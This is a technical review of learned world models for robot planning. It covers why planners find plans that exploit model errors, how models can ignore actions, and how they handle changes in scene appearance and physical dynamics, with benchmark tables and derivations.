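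In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the cross-entropy method and, after every round of the search, executed its current plan in the simulator from the same starting state. They used DINO-WM as the model on 148 problems from Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after the usual 30 and 28 percent after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In one example, the model predicts that the final plan reaches the goal, but in the simulator the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall.

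Tian and colleagues take the problems solved by the plan from at least one round and define the adversarial rate as the share of these that the final plan fails. On Wall, the rate is 52 percent, or 64 of 122 problems. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven have rates between 14 and 68 percent and six have rates of at most 8 percent. On Push-T, the rate is 8 percent for LeWorldModel and zero for DINO-WM. The rate somewhat overstates the damage because it includes problems whose only successful plan, in one of 30 rounds, succeeded by luck. On a cube-moving task with LeWorldModel, for example, the rate is 16 percent, but the success rate falls only from 68 to 64 percent.

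Keeping actions within the range of the training data is only a partial defence. It lowers the rate on Wall from 52 to 37 percent, but it changes nothing on the cube task, because almost all the actions were already in range and the model mispredicts their combination. The predicted cost is barely better than chance at distinguishing plans that still work from plans that have gone bad.

Checking the plan against the states that the model predicts for it does help. Each prediction spans five actions, and two successive latent states determine only the sum of those actions. Tian and colleagues therefore train a small network to recover this sum from pairs of successive real observations in encoded form. During the search, the planner adds a penalty whenever the sum recovered from the predicted states differs from the sum in the plan. This raises success on Wall from 39 to 76 percent without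 retraining the world model, and increases planning time by at most 3.1 percent on the tasks tested. On the cube task with replanning, success rises from 70 to 81 percent.

### A model can predict well while ignoring the action

In the Push-T recordings, an expert who is far from the block moves towards it. Anyone who sees the expert's position can guess the next action, and hence the next image, without being told the action. A model can take the same shortcut. Nam and colleagues state the argument for an expert whose action follows entirely from the state, $a = \pi_E(s)$. Consider the predictor

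$$\hat f(s,a) = f(s, \pi_E(s))$$

A world model trained only on recordings of one expert can ignore its action input $a$ and always predict the result of the expert's action. Its error on the recordings is zero, because they contain only one action for each state. A planner that uses this model to compare a push to the left with a push to the right would get the same prediction for both. More recordings of the same expert would not reveal the fault, even if they were held out for testing.

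A test that combines familiar states with familiar actions in new ways can reveal that a predictor ignores the action, because such a predictor cannot be right about two actions with different effects. The *AnyGoal* benchmark creates these combinations by changing the goal. Models train on four standard tasks and are tested on eight variants with the same physics. Taken separately, the positions and actions in each variant stay within the range of the training data. In Avoid-T, a variant of Push-T, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must lay the block across the target to form a plus sign. The table gives success rates in percent.

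| Model trained on Push-T | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 |
| Predictor given the true state | 92.7 | 100 | 70.7 |

LeWorldModel and DINO-WM collapse on Avoid-T, which ought to be the easier task because the agent only has to move through free space. LeWorldModel's one-step error is only 42 percent higher there than on Push-T. The predictor in the last row has LeWorldModel's architecture and learned from the same expert, but it receives the true positions instead of images, and it succeeds every time. The recordings therefore contained enough information about how actions move the agent. Much of the collapse must come from the encoder, which has to deal with unfamiliar arrangements of agent and block, or from latent distances that mislead the planner.

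The Sensorimotor World Model shares LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor design but replaces the Gaussian penalty with a network that must recover the action from two successive latent states. This forces the encoder to retain information about the effects of actions. That is enough on Avoid-T, but on Stack-T, which requires contact, even the predictor given the true state loses 22 points.

Nam and colleagues also tested for the shortcut directly by holding a state fixed, replacing the recorded action with others, and measuring how much the prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, as expected if the models use the shortcut. This is evidence of only a partial shortcut, because the models still respond to actions and a weak response can sometimes be correct.

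**The action-perturbation test.** A better test compares the model's response with the true one. In November 2026, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, proposed to run the simulator twice from the same state, the second time with a small change to the first action. The difference between the two outcomes is the true response $\Delta_i$, and the difference between the model's two predictions is $\hat\Delta_i$. Their score is an average over many such pairs that gives large responses more weight, and it simplifies to

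$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat\Delta_i - \Delta_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert}$$

Suppose the changed action moves the block 2 cm further. A model that predicts the extra 2 cm scores 0, one that ignores the change scores 1, and one that predicts an extra 5 cm scores 1.5. A score above 1 therefore means that the model would have been more accurate if it had ignored the change. In the experiments, this usually happened because the model predicted a response two to five times too large.

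Gaggar and colleagues retrained only the predictor of a trained TD-MPC2 agent, each time on 100,000 interactions from a different source. The results below are for five steps after the change, on a cube-pushing task and a peg-insertion task. The last row uses encodings of the real outcomes, so it shows how much of the score comes from reading positions out of the latent state.

| Training data | Push: state error | Push: AP | Peg: state error | Peg: AP |
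|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Expert with noisy actions | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Uniform grid of the workspace | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |
| Real outcomes | – | 0.37 | – | 0.19 |

One step ahead on the peg task, the expert and noisy-expert predictors have the same state error, 0.025, but the expert predictor scores 0.89 and the noisy-expert predictor 0.65. An ordinary error measure would not show this difference. Noise does not reliably lower the score, though, since one step ahead on the push task the noisy-expert predictor scores 1.31 and the expert predictor 0.76. Gaggar and colleagues did not test whether a lower score leads to better plans.

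**Recovering the action from its effect.** Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, do connect a measure of this kind to planning success. They start from how well one can infer an action from the change it causes in the latent state. If $\Xi$ stands for the latent states before and after an action $A$, the best possible decoder has an expected squared error of

$$R^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{tr} \operatorname{Var}(A \mid \Xi)\right]$$

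which is the variance in the action that remains once the change is known. If $R^*$ is high, different actions look alike in the latent space, and a planner has little basis for choosing between them.

There are two kinds of change to examine. In a real transition, the second latent state is an encoding of the actual next image. In a predicted one, it is the model's prediction. Chen and colleagues train a small decoder on each kind and test both decoders on both kinds. The four errors form the Action-Consistency Transfer Matrix, or ATM:

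| | Tested on real transitions | Tested on predicted transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder trained on real transitions | $D_{T,T}$ | $D_{T,P}$ |
| Decoder trained on predicted transitions | $D_{P,T}$ | $D_{P,P}$ |

The matrix can reveal a fault that a single error value would hide. The predictor receives the action as an input, so it can encode the action in its output in a form that never occurs in real transitions. In that case $D_{P,P}$ is low and $D_{P,T}$ is high, because the predictions differ clearly between actions but not in the way real transitions do.

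On OGBench-Cube, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube, $D_{T,T}$ correlated with planning success much more strongly than prediction loss did (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.50). Chen and colleagues then trained new versions of LeWorldModel. Making actions easier to recover from real transitions raised success on this task from 74 to 84 percent. Making them easier to recover from predicted transitions raised it only to 78 percent, although $D_{P,P}$ fell by about 70 percent. The evidence that this difference matters comes mostly from this task. On Push-T the original model already succeeded 96 percent of the time, and on TwoRoom, a simple navigation task, the version that made actions easier to recover from predicted transitions did slightly better. The difference helps explain the penalty that Tian and colleagues use. Their network learns from real transitions, so a plan does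 not score well merely because the predictor has encoded the action in a way that real transitions do not.

### A perfect model can also fail

A planner with a perfect model would succeed if prediction errors were the only problem. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested this in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, using 16 simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Their models predict in the latent spaces of five fixed, ready-made image and video encoders. By default, the planner looks five steps ahead and scores a plan by how close the nearest of the five predicted states is to a target.

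They first measured how far away the target can be. At points along an expert's demonstration, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives, using a later image from the demonstration as the target. The plannable range is the greatest tested distance at which, on average, no more than 10 percent of the alternatives score better than the expert's steps. This range was between five and ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the tasks take 16 to 53 steps.

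A predictor 81 times larger, with 305.5 million parameters instead of 3.75 million, had lower prediction errors but the same range. Training on rollouts of five predictions instead of one teaches the predictor to work from its own imperfect output. For the best encoder, this raised the range from five steps to ten, but training on rollouts of up to 20 predictions didn't raise it further. When the planner looked 20 steps ahead, the range rose to at least 20 steps.

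Alrasheed and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly, and kept the five-step rollout. This raised success from 76 to 92 percent with targets five steps ahead, but only from 40 to 41 percent with targets 20 steps ahead. The problem is the score, which is based on the assumption that every good action brings the scene closer to the target. To push a block to the left, an agent may first have to go round to its right side, and a short rollout ends before the block gets any closer to the target. When the target in the drawer-closing task was 20 steps away, about three quarters of the random alternatives scored better than the expert with the five-step rollout, but none did with a 20-step rollout.

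The next table gives the learned model's success rates over all 16 tasks. The target is an image of the finished task, except in the last row.

| Rollout | New observations | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Only at the start | 23 |
| 5 steps | Every step | 30 |
| 30 steps, same computation | Every step | 47 |
| 30 steps, six times the computation | Every step | 52 |
| 5 steps, with subgoals 5 steps ahead | Every step | 76 |

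Replanning after every step corrects the agent's starting point, but it cannot correct a score that favors the wrong actions, which limits how much it can be expected to help against disturbances. Subgoals work best because they keep both the rollout and the distance to the target short. However, these subgoals came from an expert's solution of the same episode, which a deployed robot would not have.

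Keeping rollouts short limits compounding errors, but it can reduce success more than those errors would. On eight of the tasks, with targets 20 steps away, Alrasheed and colleagues lengthened the rollout from five to 20 steps without increasing the computation. Success rose from 17 to 29 percent with the learned model and from 4 to 46 percent with the simulator. Prediction errors still matter once the rollout is long enough, but they may account for only part of the gap at 20 steps because the two planners measure distance differently.

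### What better data would cure

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, make the strongest case for data. They built MMBench2, a set of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks with the actions and rewards recorded, and trained a model of 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and they distinguish three types:

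- **Perceptual:** the encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. For example, the reconstruction of a new maze may show the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of another maze.
- **Action-marginalized:** the predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- **Scene-diverging:** impossible events appear during the rollout, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong.

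Hansen and Wang argue that all three come from gaps in the data. When they continued training with equal time for every task, instead of letting tasks with long recordings dominate, predictions became more accurate and more responsive to actions. They also collected 50 new trajectories for each of the 10 tasks left out of training and retrained the model on them. Planning scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, depended heavily on the source of the trajectories:

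| New data for unseen tasks | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent that does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where the model seemed unreliable | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these | 0.390 |

Training on data from random actions made the predicted images far more accurate, but the model scored lower on planning than the one with no new data. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences are weak evidence. Still, the pattern agrees with the results of Gaggar and colleagues, who got their worst predictor from a uniform grid, which covered the workspace most evenly. When data collection is limited, the most useful data cover the states a task passes through and include actions an expert would not have taken.

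Such data would stop the model from ignoring the action, because the recordings would contain different actions taken from similar states. Correct labels also matter. On Wall, the position labels in the released data disagree with the images, and the planner had been exploiting the resulting prediction errors. After further training on corrected labels, the model reached 82 percent success with no penalty in the search.

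Adding the plans that the search produces to the training data can reduce the planner's exploitation of model errors in other cases as well. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly runs the planner, corrects the resulting trajectories and trains the model on them. But some error will always remain, and a longer search is more likely to find plans that exploit it.

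Contact is harder to cover with training data. Push-T has a block position, a block angle, an agent position and an action, and no dataset can contain every combination. Nam and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to if each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs and the model has learned that dependence. In that case, only those few inputs must fall within the training data. An agent in free space moves the same way wherever the block is, so existing recordings are enough to predict its movement in a new arrangement. At the moment of contact, the result depends on the positions, the angle and the action together, so most of this reduction in the data needed is lost.

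More data reduces the one-step error $e$, but an accurate model of an environment that amplifies small differences must amplify them too. With $L = 1.1$, halving the one-step error from 0.01 to 0.005 extends the rollout from 20 predictions to only about 26 before the bound reaches 0.57 again. More data would not have helped the planner that already had a perfect simulator. It needed a longer rollout, a closer target or a score that gives credit for a useful detour.

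## What happens when the scene looks different?

A planner needs a correct starting state as well as a good predictor. Repainting the table in Push-T can shift the latent state and lead to a bad plan. The predictor may give wrong outcomes for the unfamiliar input, and the distance to the goal may no longer rank those outcomes correctly.

### How a new background reaches the plan

Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the new background moves the latent state. To keep the algebra simple, suppose that $\delta$ is the same wherever the block is, and that the predictor carries it forward unchanged. If the goal picture still shows the old background, the planner's cost becomes

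$$\lVert \hat z_H + \delta - z_g \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 + 2\,\delta \cdot (\hat z_H - z_g) + \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The middle term differs between plans and can change which one ranks first. Suppose the latent state has only two numbers and the goal is at (0, 0). Plan A ends at (1, 0), a squared distance of 1 from the goal, and plan B ends at (−2, 0), a squared distance of 4. A shift of (1, 3) moves the end points to (2, 3) and (−1, 3), where the squared distances are 13 and 10, so the planner now picks plan B, the worse plan.

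If the goal picture were taken after the repainting, its latent state would also shift by $\delta$, and the two shifts would cancel. But with a real encoder, the shift may vary with the block's position, and the predictor was not trained on shifted states.

According to *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026), encoders retain the background because it is a "slow feature", one that, like lighting, changes little from one frame to the next. Slow features are the easiest to predict, so a model that learns by predicting its own latent states can lower its loss by filling them with slow features. Frozen, pretrained encoders have a similar weakness. In PointMaze, where a ball must roll through a maze to a target, Toso and colleagues found that DINOv2 features vary most along a direction that mainly reflects the background and the layout. Identical positions of the ball lie far apart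 along that direction when the backgrounds differ.

### Frozen and trained encoders

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, August 2026) compared three ways of encoding a scene. LeWorldModel's encoder, trained from scratch, gives one list of numbers for the whole image, while DINO-WM's frozen DINOv2 encoder gives a separate list for each small patch. SlotContrast-WM, an object-centric model, groups frozen features from DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) into a few "slots", each of which should describe one object. In Push-T it has four slots, and the agent, the block and the anchor each get their own.

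All three models plan by distance to the goal, but DINO-WM averages the distance over $P$ patches and SlotContrast-WM averages it over $K$ slots:

$$J_{\text{patches}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \lVert \hat z_p - z_{g,p} \rVert^2, \qquad J_{\text{slots}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat z_k - z_{g,k} \rVert^2$$

A new block colour should therefore change mainly the features of the patches that show the block, or the block's slot, whereas it can change every number in LeWorldModel's single list. Other patch features can change too, because each one also depends on the rest of the image.

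Each model trained on one standard appearance. Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed one factor at a time, with 50 goals per test and three random seeds. In Push-T they used new colours, larger and smaller objects, and new shapes, such as an L or an I in place of the T. In OGBench-Cube they also changed the lighting and turned the camera by five degrees.

| Change | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | SlotContrast-WM |
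|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, object colours | Collapses | Moderate loss | Highest success |
| Push-T, background colour | Worst affected | Affected | Affected |
| Push-T, object geometry | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cube task, object colour and size | Fairly robust | Near normal | Near normal |
| Cube task, background colour and camera angle | Near chance | Near normal | Near normal |

The cube task is a weaker test than Push-T. Random actions succeed in 48 percent of its episodes, because the cube only has to end within 4 cm of its target, and SlotContrast-WM succeeds in 72.7 percent when the scene is unchanged. In Push-T, random actions succeed in 2 percent of episodes and SlotContrast-WM in 84.7 percent, so a much larger drop in success can be measured.

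Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute the failures with new shapes to contact. A new shape changes the dynamics as well as the appearance, so a better encoder alone probably won't fix those failures.

None of the tested appearances occurred in the world models' training data, but the frozen encoders had already learned from large collections of varied images. This is the most likely reason for their advantage, though the three models also differ in ways other than pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. DINO-WM's small losses to new colours in the *stable-worldmodel* tests do not settle whether pretraining helps either, because its starting score was low. The evidence that slots themselves help is weaker. Planning success in Push-T rose with slot quality (a correlation of 0.96 with one standard measure), but that test did not change the scene's appearance, and DINO-WM is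 nearly as robust without slots.

### Bisimulation

Frozen features still contain the background. Toso and colleagues try to remove it with bisimulation, the idea that two states are equivalent if they lead to the same consequences. The standard distance between two states $z$ and $z'$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$d_\pi(z,z') = \lvert r_\pi(z) - r_\pi(z') \rvert + \gamma\, W_1\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid z),\, P_\pi(\cdot \mid z')\big)$$

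The first term compares the expected rewards. In the second term, $P_\pi$ is the distribution over next states. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Two images of the same maze on different backgrounds have a distance of zero, because the ball will roll the same way in both.

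JEPA-Bisim drops the reward term, since its training data contain no rewards. A small network turns each patch's 384 DINOv2 features into 32 numbers, which together form a new latent state $w$. The predictor $T$ works on these smaller states, and training adds a penalty for pairs of states drawn from different moments:

$$\big(\lVert w - w' \rVert - \gamma \lVert T(w,a) - T(w',a') \rVert\big)^2$$

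This brings states together if their predicted successors are close. On its own, the rule would collapse all states to a single point. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two latent states. If the rule held exactly and the predictions were accurate, every distance, including $D$ itself, would be at most $\gamma D$, so $D$ would have to be zero. Another penalty must therefore keep the states spread out. Toso and colleagues require a minimum spread in every direction except the one with the most variation, which they take to represent the background.

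That exception may matter as much as bisimulation. JEPA-Bisim was trained on a single background, so its training pairs never showed the same state on two backgrounds. After 50 epochs with an ordinary spreading penalty, the representations of identical states on different backgrounds were still apart. They moved closer together after another 40 epochs with the modified penalty, although the longer training may also have contributed.

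Toso and colleagues changed the background or added coloured dots that moved through the scene without touching anything. They ran 50 episodes per condition and reported each model's drop in performance relative to its normal level. The table converts these drops into success rates in percent.

| Model | No change | Slight colour change | Colour gradient | Large colour change | Large gradient | Moving dots |
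|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PointMaze** | | | | | | |
| DINO-WM | 80 | 72 | 60 | 56 | 48 | 78 |
| DINO-WM, randomized training | 82 | 82 | 82 | 68 | 64 | 82 |
| JEPA-Bisim | 78 | 80 | 76 | 86 | 78 | 82 |
| JEPA-Bisim, encoder from scratch | 68 | 44 | 70 | 26 | 36 | 64 |
| **Push-T, 1,000 training samples** | | | | | | |
| DINO-WM | 48 | 38 | 38 | 14 | 24 | 12 |
| JEPA-Bisim | 36 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 32 | 30 |

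The second row shows domain randomization, which varies the appearance of the training data so that the model learns to ignore it. Toso and colleagues gave 40 percent of the PointMaze training data new background colours and gradients. This version of DINO-WM lost nothing under the slight colour change and the ordinary gradient, which resembled its training variation, but it lost 18 points under the large gradient, which was outside that variation. JEPA-Bisim lost nothing under the large gradient, even though it was not trained on varied backgrounds. With 50 episodes, a difference between 64 and 78 percent could be chance, but JEPA-Bisim's 18-point lead under the large colour change makes a real advantage more plausible.

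The version of JEPA-Bisim with an encoder trained from scratch is a closer comparison than the object-centric study, because it keeps the bisimulation method. Its success rate falls to 26 percent under the large colour change, so bisimulation alone does not make up for the lack of pretraining. The method also worked with two other frozen encoders, iBOT and SimDINOv2, though with SimDINOv2 the agent succeeded in only 40 percent of undisturbed episodes.

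In Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, JEPA-Bisim retains far more of its performance when the scene changes. It scores 12 points lower in the normal scene but an average of 8 points higher across the five changed ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the scene changes. Lower performance in the normal scene is a natural risk of the method, because a network that discards information may discard something useful, especially when it has few samples to learn from.

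### Models that generate video and actions together

World action models build on large video generators and learn to produce future images and robot actions together. Exposure to so much video might make them robust to new scenes. In *ST-WAM*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM-Joint, after training on tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles household objects. The test scenes came from LIBERO-Plus, which repeats the tasks with changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds and other conditions.

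Wang and colleagues found that the predicted videos often drifted back towards looking like the training scenes. For instance, a video might start with an arm on an unfamiliar tabletop and a few frames later show it working on a familiar one. They call this training-distribution hallucination. They manually checked 180 predictions, 30 per model for each of three kinds of change, and 70.6 percent clearly showed it. The effect resembles the perceptual hallucinations that Hansen and Wang found in maze reconstructions.

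The failures probably have another cause besides the hallucinated images. A related model, Fast-WAM, generates no video while it controls the robot, so hallucinated images cannot directly cause its errors. Yet its success rate falls from 97.6 percent on LIBERO to 51.5 percent on LIBERO-Plus, while Fast-WAM-Joint's falls less, from 98.5 to 59.0 percent. Learning to predict pixels may have made the internal features that guide the actions depend on how the training scenes looked.

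These models predict in the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress images and rebuild them accurately. Wang and colleagues compared this space with DINOv3 features on 290 sets of three frames: the start of a task, the same start with a changed appearance, and the end of the task. The altered start was closer to the original start than to the end in 95.2 percent of sets using DINOv3 features, but in only 60.0 percent using the VAE's latent space. A change in appearance could thus move the latent state about as far as completing the task.

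To handle changes in the scene, ST-WAM learns to predict both the VAE latents and the DINOv3 features of future images. It also uses the current image and the instruction to retrieve relevant information from the DINOv3 features of four recent frames. Like Fast-WAM, it generates no video while acting. After training on the ordinary LIBERO scenes, it scored 72.8 percent on LIBERO-Plus, 21.3 points more than Fast-WAM.

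A version that predicted only the stable DINOv3 features scored 39.7 percent on LIBERO-Plus, below Fast-WAM. A version that predicted both DINOv3 features and VAE latents, but did not retrieve past frames, scored 66.4 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the VAE latents supply fine detail and motion that DINOv3 features lack.

Wang and colleagues trained ST-WAM and Fast-WAM on five tasks with a real robot arm, using 50 demonstrations per task under fixed visual conditions. They then changed the tabletop, the lighting, the objects' appearance, or all three, and ran 30 trials per task and condition. Average success fell from 79.3 to 61.5 percent for ST-WAM and from 64.7 to 25.8 percent for Fast-WAM. With all three changes at once, ST-WAM succeeded in 48.0 percent of trials and Fast-WAM in 15.3 percent.

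**Comparison with direct policies.** A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, maps images and an instruction directly to actions, usually without predicting future images. In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (March 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues compared VLAs with world action models on LIBERO-Plus and on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, their own benchmark for a two-armed robot. The table gives success rates in percent for the visual changes and for added or rearranged objects ("layout"). The total also includes changed robot starting poses and reworded instructions. The figures for ST-WAM and Fast-WAM come from Wang and colleagues.

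| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Light | Background | Noise | Layout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LIBERO-Plus** | | | | | | | |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 96.9 | 75.4 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| X-VLA (VLA) | 98.1 | 23.4 | 88.2 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 71.4 |
| Cosmos-Policy (world action) | 98.5 | 75.8 | 96.5 | 88.9 | 92.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| GE-Act (world action) | 94.4 | 60.7 | 95.8 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
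| ST-WAM (world action) | 98.7 | 55.4 | 93.0 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 74.3 | 72.8 |
| Fast-WAM (world action) | 97.6 | 16.4 | 78.2 | 53.7 | 37.7 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| **RoboTwin 2.0-Plus** | | | | | | | |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 78.4 | 45.6 | 49.6 | 71.7 | 64.9 | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| X-VLA (VLA) | 65.6 | 23.2 | 63.1 | 58.6 | 49.7 | 34.8 | 53.1 |
| MOTUS (hybrid) | 87.0 | 21.6 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 43.1 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| LingBot-VA (world action) | 92.1 | 28.9 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 80.9 | 87.9 | 74.2 |

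Neither VLAs nor world action models consistently perform better. A VLA leads on LIBERO-Plus, while LingBot-VA, a world action model, leads on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. Much of LingBot-VA's lead comes from its higher performance on unchanged scenes. LingBot-VA and X-VLA each retain 81 percent of that initial performance, while MOTUS retains 82 percent and π0.5 retains 75 percent.

Implementation details can also matter more than the type of model. An earlier study reported that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, scored 53.6 percent overall on LIBERO-Plus and 13.8 percent with changed cameras. Zhang and colleagues ran another implementation of π0, which scored 69.4 and 61.0 percent.

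The two benchmarks also differ in how familiar the changes are to the model. The RoboTwin training data contain 50 ordinary and 500 randomized demonstrations per task, and the randomized scenes include new textures and distracting objects. LingBot-VA's scores of 91.3 percent with new backgrounds and 87.9 percent with new layouts therefore partly reflect kinds of variation it saw in training. Its 80.9 percent under image noise is better evidence of robustness to unfamiliar changes, though its 28.9 percent under changed cameras shows that this robustness is limited.

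LIBERO's own demonstrations contain no such randomization, though several of the models had learned from other robot data beforehand. Zhang and colleagues argue that video pretraining reduces the need for such data. Cosmos-Policy's score of 82.2 percent supports this, because the model had no general robot training before it learned the tasks, whereas π0.5 had learned from a wide range of robot and web data. But Fast-WAM also started from a video generator without general robot training, and it did far worse. How much video pretraining helps evidently depends a great deal on how the model uses it.

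Cosmos-Policy's predicted images stayed accurate under noise and new lighting but became distorted on some unusual backgrounds, where its success rate was also lower. Generating predictions of the future also takes time, and the world action models needed at least 4.8 times as long as π0.5 to produce each batch of actions.

### Predicting masks instead of pixels

A model can avoid learning to predict textures if its training target contains none. In *Mask World Model*, Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) train a video model to predict semantic masks, images that show the robot and each relevant object as a patch of flat colour. A separate program produces the masks for the training videos. A policy then learns to choose actions from the model's internal features, and at run time the model receives only ordinary camera images.

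Lou and colleagues tested it on four tasks with a real robot arm, after 50 demonstrations per task under normal conditions. The tests used tablecloths, lighting levels and object colours that were not in the demonstrations. Each figure is a success rate in percent over 80 trials.

| Model | Normal | Background | Light | Object colour | Mean of the three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask World Model | 67.5 | 27.5 | 56.3 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
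| GE-Act | 23.8 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| π0 | 38.8 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 26.3 | 19.2 |

Mask World Model succeeds most often in every column, but it already had much of its lead before the scene changed. It retains 62 percent of its normal performance, compared with 53 percent for GE-Act and 49 percent for π0. GE-Act normally succeeds in only 19 of 80 trials, so its retention is very uncertain. A new tablecloth still lowers Mask World Model's success rate by 40 points. One likely reason is that masks remove texture from the predictions but not from the input, so an unfamiliar tablecloth can still disturb the features the policy uses to choose its actions.

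These retention figures can't be compared directly with ST-WAM's 78 percent, because the tasks and changes in the mask study may have been harder. Wang and colleagues also tested π0, which retained 69 percent in their experiments but 49 percent in those of Lou and colleagues.

### Correcting predictions with feedback

The methods above try to prevent errors through training. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, leave the trained model as it is and use each new observation to correct its next prediction. Their method keeps a second latent state, $\bar z_t$, which records where the corrected predictions have led so far. The gap between this record and the latest encoding is $e_t = z_t - \bar z_t$. With a gain $k$ between 0 and 1, the corrected prediction and the updated record are

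$$\hat z_{t+1}^{\,\text{fb}} = f(z_t,a_t) + k\,e_t, \qquad \bar z_{t+1} = \bar z_t + \big(f(z_t,a_t) - z_t\big) + k\,e_t$$

where $f$ is the original predictor. Suppose that $f$ always falls short by 1 unit and that $k$ is 0.5. The gap starts at 0 and grows to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the corrections are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The remaining error halves at every step. An and colleagues prove that the error vanishes in the end if the predictor's own error settles to a constant. If it keeps changing, the correction lags behind.

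The corrected predictions then guide a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence. The guidance favours actions whose predicted outcome is close to a state in the expert's demonstrations. It gives more weight to the parts of the latent state that respond strongly to actions, and so less to those that mostly describe the background.

An and colleagues trained on ordinary demonstrations and tested on four LIBERO-Plus tasks, so the changes were new to both the policy and the world model. Under new lighting, the feedback reduced prediction error by 47.8 percent, and success rose from 42.2 to 46.7 percent. With new background textures, the error fell by 42.2 percent, and success rose from 59.5 to 64.9 percent. When the objects were in new places, the error fell by only 12.3 percent, but success rose more, by 8 points.

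A large correction thus brought only a modest gain under visual change. Feedback treats each new encoding as correct, so it can make the predictor match an encoding that misrepresents the scene, while the distance to the expert's states stays wrong. Weighting the latent state may reduce this distance error, but these tests did not separate its effect from that of the feedback.

The method did better when the robot arm started in an unusual pose but the scene looked normal and the camera image still reliably showed where the arm was. On a real drawer-opening task, prediction error fell by 76.4 percent and the success rate rose from 20 to 70 percent over 20 trials.

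## What happens when the dynamics change?

A repainted table can give the planner a wrong starting state. A more slippery table, or a weight hidden inside the block, does not affect the starting state but can make every prediction from it wrong. A still image does not show friction or mass, so the agent has to see something move before it can detect the change.

### A block that slides too far

Once the agent lets go of a moving block, friction slows it down at a constant rate of $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A block released at speed $v$ therefore slides a distance of

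$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

A block released at 1 metre per second slides about 0.10 m if the coefficient of friction is 0.5 and about 0.20 m if it is 0.25. Suppose a world model learned on the first surface and the target is 0.10 m away. The planner chooses a push that releases the block at 1 metre per second. On the second surface, the block passes the target at 0.71 metres per second and stops about 0.10 m beyond it.

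Replanning during the slide corrects part of the error. After a tenth of a second, the block is only 1.2 cm ahead of the prediction, but recent images show that it is moving faster than expected. A new rollout from there ends at 14.6 cm. This is better than the original prediction of 10 cm but well short of the true 20 cm, because the images correct the starting state while the predictor still uses the old friction.

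Waiting for the block to stop is worse. The agent then has to send the block back 10 cm. It chooses 1 metre per second again, and the block slides 20 cm to where it began. If $\hat\mu$ is the friction the model learned and $\mu$ is the true friction, each push multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \hat\mu/\mu$. At a true friction of 0.3, the distance shrinks by a third with every push. At 0.25 it stays the same, and below that it grows.

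Mass does not appear in the formula, so an agent can infer the friction from a free slide but not the mass. Mass matters while the agent is pushing, because the same force gives a heavier block less speed. An agent may therefore need to see several kinds of motion to work out what has changed.

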